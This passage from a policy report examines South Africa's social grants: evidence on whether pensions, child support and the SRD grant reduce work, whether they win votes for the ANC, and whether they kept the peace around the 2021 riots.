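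Male pride is another possible explanation, and Dawson and Fouksman give it some weight. Joel said that grants destroyed the proper order between men and women. Mandla, who earned good money from letting property, refused to support his two children and said that men would pay if the state stopped giving money to women. This pride may explain why men in Zandspruit were so bitter about child support, but women in Jeppestown were just as attached to the two-way rule. In the 2018 survey, 54% of men and 53% of women wanted fit adults to work for state money.

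People still hold a moral belief about who deserves help. The 2005 experiment offered every imaginary person the same help from the same state, and respondents still ranked them by how far they were to blame for needing it. But this belief is weaker than the interviews suggest. It leads people to put jobs first and to distrust anyone who does not want one, yet most still approve of a grant for a person who cannot find work. Millions of unemployed adults now draw the SRD grant, but many may take it out of need without thinking that the state owes it to them. To find out, researchers would have to ask recipients whether the money is theirs by right, which none of these surveys did.

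## Do grants make people stop working?

Three in five South Africans told Afrobarometer in 2018 that people become lazy when they rely on grants. The standard model in economics textbooks partly supports this view. In it, people work because they need the money and would otherwise rather have free time. When they get income without working, they need their wages less, so they spend part of the gain and take the rest as free time. A cleaner who works 40 hours a week and starts to get R1,000 a month from the state might cut her hours to 35 and still have more money than before.

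Old people seem to work less when they receive a grant, as the model predicts. *Household responses to the cessation of grant income* (Ranchhod, 2017) found that 37% of the 59-year-olds in its sample of African and coloured households had a job, but only 21% of the 61-year-olds, who were old enough for a pension. Some people would have retired between those ages anyway. Few people object to this, because the pension exists so that old people can stop working.

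The prediction that grants make people work less can fail for jobless adults of working age, for two reasons. First, they may be too poor to look for work, and a grant can cover the expense. Job seekers need money for taxis, phone data and printed CVs, and a woman who wants to sell vegetables has to buy them first. Banks rarely lend for such things. Second, a grant makes failure less dangerous, because a trader whose stock rots can still eat that month.

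The other reason is that people may have few jobs to turn down. The model assumes that people choose how much they work, but a man who has been unemployed for five years has more free time than he wants and no job to give up. Where jobs are this scarce, a grant can neither reduce nor increase work by much.

### Living with a pensioner

Economists first tested these ideas on the old-age pension, because it is large and starts at a known age. In 1993 it paid R370 a month, more than twice the median African income per head. Women qualified at 60 and men at 65. A family with a 61-year-old grandmother should be much like one with a 58-year-old grandmother, except that the older woman has a pension. If the younger adults in the two families work different amounts, the pension is probably the cause.

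In *Public Policy and Extended Families* (2003), Bertrand, Miller and Mullainathan compared three-generation households in a 1993 national survey. Men of working age were much less likely to have a job or look for one if an older relative had reached pension age, but women's behaviour did not differ. The drop was smaller in large families, where more people shared the money, and among educated men, who could earn more. It was larger when a woman drew the pension than when a man did, and larger among middle-aged men than young ones. They suspected that the men with the most authority in the family were getting most of their mothers' money.

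The survey covered the jobs only of people who had slept at home for more than half of the past month. That left out many rural workers, who lived near their jobs in the cities or on the mines and came home a few times a year. Posel, Fairburn and Lund (2004), in *Labour Migration and Households*, used the same survey but also counted absent members. In rural three-generation households, 19% of adults aged 16 to 50 were away working or looking for work, while 17% lived at home and had a job. Households with someone of pension age had a slightly smaller share of members working at home than other households (16% against 18%) but a larger share away (22% against 16%).

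After accounting for age, schooling and family make-up, Posel and colleagues found that the pension was linked to more migration only among women, and mainly when an older woman drew it. They suggest that a grandmother can pay for the journey and the first weeks in town, and look after the children who stay behind. But some of the women who had left were still looking for work. A single survey also cannot show whether the women left after the pension began, or had already left and kept ties with a household that had money.

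Ardington, Case and Hosegood (2009), in *Labor Supply Responses to Large Social Transfers*, followed the same people through two surveys of a poor district in northern KwaZulu-Natal, from 2001 and from 2003 to 2004, so they could check the order of events. In the second survey alone, men who lived with a pensioner were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job, which agrees with the study by Bertrand and colleagues. When Ardington and colleagues included household members who were away, the gap shrank to about 1 point, small enough to be chance.

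They then looked at people whose household had gained or lost a pensioner between the surveys. Employment rose by about 3 percentage points when a household gained a pensioner, because people left home to work, and fell by about as much when it lost one, because they came back. Among those who had not been migrants before, a new pension raised the chance of leaving for work by 7 points.

Following people over time also showed that the single surveys were misleading because jobless people move in with relatives who have a pension. Of the adults who joined a pension household between the two surveys, 22% had a job, compared with 29% of those who joined other households. Nearly 60% of the jobless newcomers had never worked, and almost 90% had not worked in the past year, so the pension can hardly have made them quit.

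This is better evidence than a single survey, but it comes from one rural district. Employment rose when a household gained a pensioner, but the rise was small enough to be chance, so the result depends heavily on households that lost one. In about three-quarters of those cases the pensioner had died. A death can bring a worker home for reasons other than money, such as having nobody else to look after the children.

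Abel (2019), in *Unintended Labor Supply Effects of Cash Transfer Programs*, reached the opposite conclusion with national data. An earlier version, Abel (2013), in *Unintended Labour Supply Effects of Cash Transfer Programmes*, details the comparison, which covers about 10,000 African adults aged 18 to 59 interviewed in 2008 and again in 2010 or 2011. If an unemployed woman's household gained someone of pension age, she was 6.5 percentage points less likely to find a job. Employed people whose household lost a pensioner were about 10 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs. Adults whose households gained pension money also raised the lowest wage they said they would accept. Mothers worked less, which counts against the idea that pensioners free them to work by minding the children.

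Abel also found a way to separate the effect of the money from the effect of a relative's age. Between 15% and 20% of new pensioners had already been drawing a disability grant, which pays the same amount and turns into a pension at 60, so their families had a relative who reached pension age but no extra income. Comparing them with other families suggested that the money was what reduced work.

But only 778 of the adults lived in households where the number of people of pension age had changed, and Abel warns that some of the estimates are imprecise. These adults were also less likely to have a salaried job in 2008 (about 19%, compared with 29% of the others). South Africa went into recession between the two visits, and that alone may have left people with weak ties to the labour market worse off.

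The studies may disagree partly because they covered different places. Abel found larger effects in the big cities than in the countryside. People in remote villages have to leave to find work, and a pension pays for the trip. In Johannesburg, people already live where the jobs are, so a share of a pension mostly helps them hold out for better pay, as the young men in Zandspruit did when they turned down roadside work at R50 a day.

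Ranchhod's study used national surveys from 2010 to 2014 and found that more adults in a household had jobs after a pensioner died or moved out. This does not settle whether the pension had discouraged work, because the surveys covered only people living at the address. A son who came back from another town and found work nearby would count as an extra worker, even if he had a job before.

### Mothers and the child grant

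The child support grant is smaller than the pension, but it allows a cleaner comparison. When the age limit rose to 14 in 2005, a mother whose child had just turned 14 got nothing, while a mother whose child was a year younger could draw the grant for about a year. The two mothers had little other reason to differ. Tondini (2022), in *The Lasting Labor-Market Effects of Cash Transfers*, used such differences in eligibility to measure the effect of a year of the grant, worth a total of about $400.

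Mothers who got the money were more likely to look for work, especially those living without a partner. Five years after the payments stopped, they were as likely to have a job as mothers who had received nothing, and did similar kinds of work, though slightly fewer did farm labour. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Informality* (Tondini, 2017), a draft of the research, reported that the grant moved mothers into formal jobs. The published article does not make that claim, so it would be unwise to rely on the draft's finding.

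This result fits both reasons for doubting the textbook prediction. The grant paid for job searches, but they did not lead to lasting work because there were too few jobs.

### Paying the unemployed themselves

The SRD grant is a more direct test, since it goes to jobless adults and not to their mothers or children. But recipients differ from other jobless people. In the first year, they were more likely to be men and less likely to live in towns. *The labour market effects of cash transfers to the unemployed* (Bhorat and Köhler, 2024) accounts for this by comparing changes over time. If 12% of recipients find work in the months after their first payment, and 7% of similar people who have not yet had the grant do so in the same months, the method attributes the 5-point difference to the grant. This is only right if employment in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without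 the grant.

South Africa's labour force survey is usually hard to use for following people over time, because the statistics office keeps replacing the households it visits. During the pandemic it telephoned the same people every quarter, so Bhorat and Köhler could follow about 20,500 adults from early 2020 to early 2021. Köhler, Stanwix and Bhorat (2026) extended the work to 2021 and 2022 in *Cash transfers and labour supply under structural unemployment*, and summarised their results for Econ3x3. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

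| Change in the chance of | On getting the grant, 2020–21 | On getting the grant, 2021–22 | On losing the grant, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for work | +4.4 | +3.4 | −7.1 |
| Trying to start a business | +4.0 | +1.5 | – |
| Having a job, on average | +6.0 | +2.2 | nearly −3 |
| Having a job, first quarter | +9.6 | +2.6 | negative |
| Having a job, third quarter | about 0 | about 0 | more negative than at first |
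| Source | Bhorat and Köhler | Econ3x3 | Econ3x3 |

Neither study found that recipients worked less. Both found a rise in employment that had disappeared by the third quarter. In the first study, most of the extra jobs were with an employer, and about a third were self-employment.

The figures for 2020 and 2021 are less reliable. The survey never asked about the SRD grant, so Bhorat and Köhler assumed that people who reported some "other" state grant were receiving it. That is reasonable, because the number of such answers jumped from about 150 a quarter to more than 1,600. But by the end of 2020 the state was paying the grant to about 6 million people, or 15% of working-age adults, while the share of respondents who reported an "other" grant had risen by less than 8 percentage points. Many recipients were therefore probably in the comparison group, which would make any effect look smaller.

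The lockdown may have pushed the estimate up. A waiter who lost his job in April 2020 could claim the grant and go back to the restaurant when it reopened, and in the data it would look as if the grant had helped him find work. The estimated effect was largest, at 12.5 percentage points, for people who first reported the grant in early 2021, when the rules had eased. For the few who reported it in mid-2020, the same method gives a 38-point fall in employment, which is not believable. Polity's *Special Covid-19 grants not only provided income relief* (2023) had earlier estimated a rise in employment of just under 3 points and found no effect on job search.

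The later figure of 2.2 points comes from a more normal period and is probably more accurate. If it held for all 8.2 million recipients today, about 180,000 more people would have work, or roughly one for every 48 unemployed people. Even that may be too high, because where vacancies are scarce, a recipient with taxi fare may get a job that would otherwise have gone to a neighbour without it. The method would then add the neighbour's loss to the recipient's gain when measuring the grant's effect, although the number of jobs had not changed.

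An experiment that Bhorat and Köhler describe points to the same conclusion. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Sandra Sequeira gave South African job-seekers subsidised transport. The job-seekers searched more at first, but when they found no work they lost patience and began to look closer to home, where jobs were also scarce. Their chances of finding work did not improve.

### After the grant stops

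Employment fell more when people stopped receiving the grant than it had risen when they started. The losses grew with time, and former recipients ended up less likely to have a job than before they first got the money. Köhler and his co-authors attribute the gains to the grant making it cheaper to look for work and less risky to start a business. The losses may have occurred because people without the grant could no longer afford to search or take risks.

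Other events may have added to the losses. The grant lapsed for everyone between April and July 2021, when the government was tightening Covid restrictions again and rioters were burning shops and warehouses. People who had relied on the grant may have lived in the places that suffered most. Still, taking the money away did not push people into work, which goes against the Cabinet's hope in 2006 for "exit strategies" from grants.

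Other unemployed adults in the household reacted in the opposite way from the recipients. They searched less for work when a relative got the grant, and more when the relative lost it. The more grants a household gained or lost, the larger the reaction. Köhler et al. call this a rational adjustment to having more money, not dependency. But in standard economic theory, people who make less effort to earn money because they need it less are also rational, and these relatives behaved as that theory predicts. The stronger defence is that their search was achieving little. If a brother stops paying R40 for a taxi to a factory that isn't hiring, the household saves R40 and the country loses no output.

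Results for the older grants are just as mixed. Bhorat and Köhler's review lists one study in which child support raised employment among mothers and another in which it lowered employment among the adults who lived with them, particularly women. One study of the disability grant found no effect on work, and two found that fewer people looked for work. This may not be a problem, since the grant is for people doctors have judged unfit to work.

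### Depending on relatives

An adult with neither a job nor a grant still depends on other people, although politicians who worry about dependency mean dependence on the state. According to Köhler et al., about 12 million unemployed South Africans had no regular income of their own before 2020. They lived mostly on their relatives' wages and pensions.

Pensioners provide much of this support. Abel cites research in which 85% of households with a pension called pensions and grants their most important source of income, and only 7% of pensioners lived without an adult aged between 19 and 50. The economists Stephan Klasen and Ingrid Woolard, cited by Ranchhod and by Ardington and colleagues, found that unemployed people across the country tend to live where a relative can support them. For many, this means living with a pensioner in a village with no employers, so the support they live on can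 also keep them far from jobs.

State money replaces part of this private help. The economist Robert Jensen estimated that for every rand of pension an old person received, her children sent home 25 to 30 cents less, as Ranchhod reports. Suppose the grandmother in the Eastern Cape had a third child with a job in Cape Town. If Jensen's estimate still held, her R2,400 pension would lead that child to send home R600 to R720 less a month, leaving her about R1,700 better off.

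Some economists count this as a leak, because taxpayers' money meant for an old woman also helps her employed daughter. But the daughter is probably not rich. Family support also works like a tax on her wages, since the more she earns, the more her relatives can ask for. That was why Lwazi, in Zandspruit, did not want a low-wage job. By lightening the obligation to support jobless relatives, grants can make work more attractive, though critics say they discourage it.

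Jobless people who rely on family support lose some of their freedom. A grown man who eats his mother's food has to put up with her opinion of him, and a woman who depends on a violent partner may not be able to leave. The support also stops when the earner loses a job or the pensioner dies. A grant of R370 lets a person rely a little less on one particular relative, though it does not make anyone independent.

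Ferguson, in *Give a Man a Fish*, questions whether dependence is bad. He argues that in much of southern Africa before colonial rule, land was plentiful and people were scarce, so chiefs competed for followers. People without a protector looked for one, because followers had a place in the community and a claim to food and safety. Mines and white-owned farms later needed workers too, though on much harsher terms. On his account, this changed when the economy stopped needing so many workers, and people who were ready to attach themselves to somebody could find no one to take them on. He therefore sees a poor man who looks for a boss, or for a government that will take care of him, as someone trying to belong.

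This helps explain why the people Fouksman met in Jeppestown did not mind depending on the state for jobs or loans. A grant may not offer the same kind of belonging. SASSA checks a recipient's bank account every month but expects nothing from him and does not know him. Ferguson does not deny that ties between chiefs and followers were unequal, but his account makes it easy to forget how much obedience a protector could demand.

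A small grant may do more for a person's place in the family than for their ties with the state. A man who can put R370 towards the electricity can contribute to the household, as did the guests in the 2009 Cape Town survey who cooked or cleaned.

### Would a larger grant have the same effects?

None of this evidence shows what a generous grant would do. When the SRD grant was R350, it was 6% of the median monthly wage, so hardly anyone would have turned down a steady job to keep it. The old-age pension is far larger, and it is the grant for which some researchers found that working-age adults worked less.

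A larger payment did reduce work in Spain. *The Employment Effects of Generous and Unconditional Cash Support* (2023) reports an experiment in which low-income families were chosen at random to receive a generous transfer. After two years, people in these families were 20% less likely to work than those in the comparison group. Adding a programme to help them into work made no difference. The drop was smaller when families lost less of the transfer for each extra euro they earned. Most of the drop came from people with children, who seem to have spent more time looking after them.

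The rule about earnings would matter in South Africa too. A recipient who earns R624 a month can keep the SRD grant and has R994, while one who earns R700 loses the grant and has R700. At present this affects only people with tiny incomes. If the grant were as large as the old-age pension and the limit stayed at R624, anyone who took a job paying between R625 and R3,023 would be poorer than someone who earned R624.

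The SRD grant has also never been secure. Few people would leave a job for a payment that the government might end next March, but more might do so for one that lasted until they were 60. The regular payments in Iran and Alaska are a better guide to how a lasting income affects work, although neither place has unemployment on South Africa's scale.

Scarce jobs could limit how much a large grant reduces employment. If a security guard in Johannesburg quit because the state paid him enough to live on, his employer could replace him within days from the 8.6 million people looking for work. The same number of people would have jobs, and the guard's job would have gone to someone who wanted it more. Employment would fall only if so many people held out for better pay that employers had to raise wages and then hired fewer workers. No grant in southern Africa has been large enough to test this.

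## Do grants win votes and loyalty?

A government that pays two in five people every month might expect some of them to vote for it out of gratitude. In 2014 an ANC provincial minister reportedly told voters in KwaZulu-Natal that people who took grants and backed the opposition were "stealing from government". *Social grants and voting in South Africa* (Seekings, 2019) cites the remark as an attempt to use grants to win votes. In January 2024, according to BusinessTech, critics accused President Ramaphosa of "fearmongering" after a warning that grants would be at risk under another party.

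Some researchers and political analysts call South Africa's grant system a form of vote-buying. Recipients might vote for the ANC because they are grateful or because they are afraid of losing the money. Others argue that gratitude and fear matter little once people see the grant as a right. A pensioner who qualifies gets her R2,400 from SASSA however she votes, so on this view she has no more reason to feel indebted to the ANC than a parent whose child has a place at a state school.

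Research on Latin America gives some support to both views. Seekings reports that the political scientist Cesar Zucco found that expanding cash grants in Brazil won votes for the Workers' Party in 2006 and 2010 and for the previous governing party in 2002, though Zucco thought the gain might not last. Corrêa and Cheibub (2016), in *Anti-Incumbent Effects of Conditional Cash Transfer Programs*, agreed that recipients lean towards the government, but found that other voters, some of them former supporters, turned against it. In Mexico, Imai and colleagues found no effect on votes or turnout, according to *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*. They attributed this to the fixed rules for paying the money, which left politicians few favours to hand out.

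### Recipients and the ANC

The fullest South African evidence comes from five national surveys led by Leila Patel and Yolanda Sadie at the University of Johannesburg. In each round, Ipsos interviewers visited about 3,500 adults at home and asked whether they received a grant and which party they would vote for or, in the 2019 round, which party they had voted for in that year's election. Patel, Sadie and Bryer reported the first round, from October 2017, in *Monitoring the Influence of Socio-Economic Rights Implementation on Voter Preferences*. The team covered the later rounds in *Explaining Voter Choice in the 2019 Elections* (2020), *Factors Determining Voter Choice Between 2017 and 2020* (2021) and *Factors determining voter choice in South Africa's 2024 national general elections* (2024).

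The table leaves out people who named no party. From 2019, interviewers also asked people how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, with a statement that they feared a new ruling party would end the grants. The last column shows how much the odds of voting ANC rose with each step towards strong agreement.

| Survey | Recipients choosing the ANC | Other people choosing the ANC | Effect of fear on the odds |
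|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 73% | 61% | measured differently |
| 2018 | 73% | 66% | – |
| 2019 | 75% | 70% | +13% |
| 2020 | 74% | 67% | +25% |
| 2023 | 47% | 39% | +4%, which may be chance |

Grant recipients favoured the ANC more than other people did in all five rounds. But recipients are more often black, female and rural, and such voters lean towards the ANC for other reasons. When Patel's team compared people who were alike in these respects and in income, schooling and trust in institutions, receiving a grant made no measurable difference to support for the ANC in any round.

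This comparison has two weaknesses. It leaves out about half of each sample, including everyone who refused to state an income. It also holds trust in institutions constant, so it would miss any votes that a grant won by making people trust the state.

Seekings looked for such a hidden effect in the 2018 Afrobarometer survey. Half of the people in households with a grant said they would vote ANC, compared with 40% of the others, but the gap again vanished once he allowed for other differences between the two groups. After the same adjustments, people in grant households neither rated the government's performance more highly nor felt closer to the ANC. People who approved of grants rated the government slightly lower, perhaps because those who thought it was failing on jobs saw more need for grants. People who disapproved of grants were no less likely to vote ANC, so he found no sign of a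 Brazilian-style backlash.

Grants may still increase turnout. In the same survey, 67% of people in grant households said they had voted in the last election, compared with 58% of people in other households, and age and race did not explain the difference. But in a 2015 survey a similar gap disappeared after adjustment for age and race, and people generally overstate how often they vote.

### Fear of losing the grant

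The evidence that people feared losing grants at first seemed stronger. *Voting Behaviour and the Influence of Social Protection* (Patel, Sadie and colleagues, 2014) drew on a 2013 survey of 1,204 adults in three poor areas. According to Seekings, 44% of them did not accept that a person could get a grant regardless of how they voted. Only 51% were confident that the payments would continue if the ANC lost power. In the national surveys, 44% of people in 2019 and 40% in 2020 said they were afraid that another party would stop the grants. An article on the second round had the headline *Grants are ANC's ace card in polls* (DispatchLIVE, 2019).

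The effect was fairly large in 2020. If a woman who strongly disagrees with the statement about fear has an even chance of voting ANC, a similar woman who strongly agrees would have a 71% chance. The effect looked even larger in 2017, but the researchers had measured fear by asking people why they chose their party, and "I am afraid that another party will not give me a grant" is mainly a reason to choose the party in power.

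Even the later figures cannot show that fear of losing grants changed how people voted. Loyal ANC supporters are more likely to believe the worst of the opposition, so loyalty may have caused the fear. The 2013 survey fits this explanation, because ANC voters were the least confident that grants would survive a change of government and opposition supporters were the most confident.

By late 2023 the link between fear of losing a grant and voting had almost disappeared. In The Conversation's *Over 26 million South Africans get a social grant*, Patel and Sadie suggest that the SRD grant had brought in younger recipients who had never been attached to the ANC, and that people had become more confident of their right to the money.

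Part of the change may come from different survey questions. Until 2020 the team measured trust across seven institutions, including the courts, the police and the media. In 2023 it used only three, one of which was "the ANC government". Anyone who trusts the ANC government will probably vote for it, so fear can explain little of the vote once trust is accounted for. The margins of error of the 2019 and 2023 estimates also overlap. The interviews ended before the warning of January 2024, so the survey could not measure any fear the warning caused.

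### More grants, fewer ANC votes

The ANC won its largest share of the national vote, about 70%, in 2004, when far fewer people received grants. In 2019, when the state was paying about 18 million grants a month, the ANC won 57.5%. By the 2024 election the state was paying more than 26 million grants a month, mainly because of the SRD grant, and the ANC won 40.2% and lost its majority in Parliament.

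Between the 2020 and 2023 surveys, support for the ANC fell by 27 points among recipients and 28 points among everyone else. Patel and colleagues stress how many recipients had moved to the opposition, and suggest they did so because the SRD grant changed who the recipients were. That cannot be the main reason, since support fell just as much among people without grants.

The ANC might have done worse without the grants, but probably not by much. In 2023, 43% of respondents received a grant, and recipients were 8 points more likely to choose the ANC. If grants caused the whole gap, they added three or four points to the party's total. Seekings' household figures would raise that maximum to about seven. The ANC's vote share fell by 17 points between 2019 and 2024.

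The ANC lost more support in the local elections of 4 November 2026, a few weeks after the government had extended the SRD grant again. Xinhua's *South Africa's ANC remains largest party despite vote decline* (2026) cites electoral commission figures that put the ANC at 30.8%, down from 45.6% in 2021, and its main rival, the Democratic Alliance (DA), at 24.6%. The MK Party of former president Jacob Zuma won 9.8% in its first local contest. Turnout rose from 46% to 52%, so voters staying at home cannot explain the result. GroundUp counts 54 councils under ANC control, down from 122.

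According to allAfrica's *South Africa's ANC Hit by Worst-Ever Performance in Local Elections* (2026), voters blamed the party for water and electricity shortages. Municipalities handle much of that supply, while the national government pays the grants, so a local election is a weaker test of gratitude for them than a national one. Local and national voting may differ little, though, since only 6% of Patel and colleagues' respondents in 2020 named different parties for the two.

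Promising larger grants has not reliably won votes either. The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a radical left-wing party, has made some of the loudest promises. Daily Maverick's *From 47.5 Percent to 32.5 Percent* (2026), which uses a slightly different count from the commission's, shows the party's share of the local vote falling from 10.5% to 6.4%.

### A pension promise in Botswana

In Botswana, an opposition alliance did win after promising more. The Botswana Democratic Party had governed since independence in 1966 and had introduced the old-age pension. Seekings credits public provision in rural areas with part of the party's long success. Before the October 2024 election, the Umbrella for Democratic Change, or UDC (2024), promised to raise the pension from P830 to P1,800 a month and lower the qualifying age from 65 to 60. Mmegi's *Boko dangles dikano on the campaign trail* reports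 that the UDC's leader, Duma Boko, told a rally that pensioners would see the P1,800 in their accounts by the end of November. The UDC won, and the old ruling party kept only four seats.

The new government's first budget, in February 2025, raised the pension by more than two-thirds, to P1,400. The increase was only about three-fifths of what Boko had promised, and it came months late. According to Mmegi, the largest opposition party supported the new amount and had itself proposed P1,500, but wanted to exclude old people who could provide for themselves. In *Response to the 2025 Budget Speech*, its leader, Saleshando (2025), accused the government of winning through "deception and untruthfulness".

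In April 2025 a governing-party MP said that P1,400 was a first step and that people would qualify at 60 from the following year (Daily News, *Moswaane unveils government initiatives*). In August 2026 the finance minister, Ndaba Gaolathe, warned that the country could not afford P4.1 billion a year of social promises, including pensions for people aged 60 to 64 (Monnaatlala, 2026, *Economy too fragile for P4.1Bn social spending package, warns Gaolathe*). Later that month another minister conceded that the government had not yet fulfilled several of its most prominent promises (Lute, 2026, *Mohwasa points to delivery at Midterm, but flagship promises remain incomplete*).

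Nobody can say how many votes the pension promise won, because Botswana's diamond sales had slumped and the UDC had also promised up to half a million jobs. The election shows more clearly that paying a pension doesn't guarantee votes, since the losing party had paid one to almost everyone over 65 for 28 years and still lost nearly all its seats.

Promises of grants have had mixed results elsewhere in the region. Seekings describes how Malawi's president, Joyce Banda, campaigned in 2014 as the champion of handouts and came third, behind candidates whose parties promised to help farmers grow more. In Namibia, President Geingob promised to raise the old-age pension to N$3,000. An opinion article on allAfrica complains that the 2026 budget added only N$100, leaving the pension at little more than half the promised amount. Geingob's party had still won the 2024 election, held after his death.

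### Who argues against grants?

South Africa's larger opposition parties mostly compete to offer larger grants. In 2024 both the DA and the EFF said they would increase grants, according to Independent on Saturday's *Social grants will not win over voters in the elections, study shows* (2024). The DA, which favours free markets, wanted to raise the child support grant from R510 to R760. ActionSA, a smaller party, said the SRD grant was too low.

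*Granting freedom*, by Runciman, Roberts and colleagues, reports online surveys from 2020 and 2021 in which 75% of ANC supporters, 73% of EFF supporters and 69% of DA supporters backed higher grants during the pandemic. DA supporters were the most likely to support a basic income, at 62%, against 51% of ANC supporters. The DA's voter base helps explain this, because the party draws many of its votes from coloured, Indian and white South Africans, and all three groups favoured a basic income more than black Africans did.

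Opponents usually ask for conditions, and some of the best-known opponents have been in the ANC. Trevor Manuel and Joel Netshitenzhe liked to quote a warning against living on handouts that they attributed to Cicero, but it comes from a 1965 novel. The academic Celeste Campher argues for conditions more fully in *The Case for a 'Workable' Basic Income Grant for Addressing Income Inequality*. She would pay unemployed people only if they attended training, and caregivers only if they kept children in school. She thinks open-ended grants increase public debt and dependency, and points out that South Africa had 313 workers for every 100 grants in 2001 but only 91 in 2019.

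The debt is a serious worry, since an expensive new grant would need higher taxes or more borrowing. But the ratio is a poor measure of dependency. It fell largely because the state began to pay grants for millions of poor children, who were too young to work. Campher also notes that continuing to extend the SRD grant could damage public finances, while ending it could lose the ANC votes.

### Why the programme can outlast the party

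Trust predicts votes much better than grants do. In 2020, Patel and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in institutions, on a five-point scale, nearly doubled the odds of voting ANC. The 2024 brief reports that trust in Ramaphosa had risen to 77% by 2023, but this looks like a mistake, because it also gives 77% as the amount by which trusting him raised the odds of voting ANC.

Other surveys found that trust fell while the number of grant recipients grew. The share of South Africans who trust their local councillors is 26%, down from 42% in 2011 (Afrobarometer, 2026, *Ahead of municipal elections, South Africans vent frustration with local government*). Ipsos' *Nearly half of South Africans feel politically homeless ahead of local elections* reports that 47% think no party represents their views. The share who prefer democracy to other kinds of government has dropped from 67%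 in the mid-2000s to about 36%, according to The Citizen's *'Worrying trends'* (2026). Grants have evidently not produced general loyalty to the state, although trust might have fallen further without them.

People seem to distinguish between the office that pays them and politicians. In 2020, 59% of respondents trusted SASSA, compared with 47% for Parliament and 33% for their local councillor.

This helps to explain how a programme can survive even if its founders lose power. A grandmother's pension gives her a reason to vote ANC only if she thinks the DA would cut it. Once both parties promise to pay it, she can vote on jobs, water or corruption. In 2023, people most often gave jobs as a reason for their choice of party (55%), although 44% also mentioned grants. If a party did propose to abolish the pension, millions of people would have a reason to vote against that party. The grants have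 continued since 2024, when the ANC had to start sharing national power with the DA and others.

Votes protect a grant from abolition better than from gradual cuts. Ministers can let inflation shrink it or tighten the rules, as the ANC government did with disability grants, and few voters will notice in any one year. The SRD grant is the most exposed because 73% of grant recipients aged 18 to 24 depend on it, according to Ipsos, and young people are less likely to register to vote. People aged 18 to 34 made up 51% of the adults in the 2023 survey but 42% of the voters registered for the 2024 election.

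## Do grants keep the peace and hold society together?

A grant that wins no votes may still be worth its cost to a government if it prevents riots. South Africa came close to testing this by accident in 2021. The state stopped paying unemployed adults at the end of April, deadly riots broke out ten weeks later, and within a week of their end the president announced that the payments would return.

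### The riots of July 2021

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 April | The SRD grant ends, and about six million adults lose R350 a month |
| 28 June | The government tightens the lockdown against a new wave of Covid-19 |
| 29 June | The Constitutional Court sentences former president Jacob Zuma to 15 months for refusing to obey its order in a case about a corruption inquiry |
| 7 July | Zuma goes to prison |
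| 8–19 July | Rioters burn and loot in KwaZulu-Natal, Zuma's home province, and in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg |
| 25 July | President Ramaphosa announces that the grant will return until March 2022 |

About 353 people died in the riots, according to the South African Human Rights Commission (2024), a state body that held public hearings on them. The riots caused about R50 billion in damage and affected some 40,000 businesses and 50,000 informal traders.

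The Commission concluded that well-funded people had planned the worst of the riots. They blocked two motorways, disabled fire and alarm systems, destroyed warehouses and blew up cash machines. Poorer people then joined in. Tshidi Madibakwana, who chaired a residents' forum in Soweto, told the hearings that organised looters raided a mall, word spread on WhatsApp, and neighbours came to see what was left. The Commission called poverty "a major factor in the spread, extent, and scale" of the riots, but not their cause.

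The Commission's account of the motive is less convincing. It could not identify the organisers but thought they probably meant to destabilise the economy, and it found no evidence linking the riots to Zuma's imprisonment. Yet its own witnesses reported that rioters in Pietermaritzburg had sprayed "Free Zuma" on the walls of businesses, and one witness, the employers' federation Business Unity South Africa, blamed the quarrel inside the ANC. An expert panel that Ramaphosa appointed also named the party's factional battles as a serious source of instability. Zuma's jailing very probably triggered the riots, though nobody has proved that his allies planned them.

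Ebrahim Patel, then the trade minister, told the Commission that people with their own agenda had thrown a match on "dry tinder". Ending the grant may have made unrest more likely. The R350 a month was about three-fifths of what a person needed for food, and looters in the Johannesburg township of Alexandra took food and nappies as well as expensive sneakers. Lindiwe Zulu, then the minister responsible for grants, said it was easier to mobilise people "when they feel they have very little to lose".

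But unemployed adults had lost the grant in all nine provinces, and the rioting was mostly in two. Patel pointed out that unemployment was highest in the Eastern Cape and the Free State, not in the two where most of the rioting took place. The stricter lockdown also cost people income in the weeks just before the riots. Themba Makhubela, who spoke for a housing committee in Soweto, saw people who depended on grants among the looters. And South Africa had no grant for unemployed adults during its first 26 years of democracy, yet it had not seen looting on this scale.

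Losing the grant did not visibly increase public demand for it either. Runciman and colleagues found that 63% of adults supported the SRD grant at the turn of the year, while the state was still paying it, and 64% wanted it back in a survey that ran from 25 June to 12 July. That survey covered the whole public, most of whom had never received the grant. Respondents could also send a message to the president, and grants and jobs each came up in 19% of messages. One woman in the Western Cape wrote that her family was "more scared of dying from poverty than covid".

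The sequence fits the idea that grants keep the peace, but it is weak evidence for it. Comparing neighbourhoods that had lost many grants with similar ones that had lost few would give much stronger evidence. The Commission relied on 54 oral testimonies and more than 120 written submissions, which help explain how looting spread but not how much less there would have been if the grant had continued.

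The timing is better evidence about the government. Campaigners had been asking for the grant's return since April, and ministers gave way six days after the violence stopped. Stephen Devereux, who was advising the government on basic income, wrote that week that the looting was partly an outburst of anger at exclusion, and that the grant would "make everyone feel recognised and included". In *Has basic income finally arrived in South Africa?*, Devereux (2021) put the grant's cost at R42 billion a year for ten million people. That was less than the damage from 12 days of rioting, which gave even ministers who did not share his view of the rioters a reason to restore the grant.

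The government still paid as little as it could. The Pietermaritzburg Economic Justice and Dignity group, which tracks food prices for poor households, complained in its *July 2021 Household Affordability Index* (2021) that the government had restored only one of its pandemic relief measures, and at the old amount.

Keeping the peace is also an awkward reason to provide an income, because it favours whoever can cause trouble. It gives a jobless man who lives near a Durban warehouse a stronger claim than one in an Eastern Cape village, who may be poorer. And a state that pays after a riot gives people some reason to think that rioting works. Riots can also hurt people who depend on grants. In July 2021 rioters destroyed post offices and SASSA offices, and firms that carry cash stopped work, so grants arrived late. Food banks fed more than 570,000 people in the two affected provinces.

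### Cash, crime and protest

Thandi, a 60-year-old woman in Jeppestown, told Fouksman that a grant for everyone might reduce crime. Many South Africans would agree, but the South African evidence is thin, much thinner than the evidence on whether grants discourage work. The fall in crime at Otjivero in Namibia is hard to interpret without a comparison village. Researchers could get better evidence from data South Africa already has by comparing arrests among SRD applicants just below and just above the income limit.

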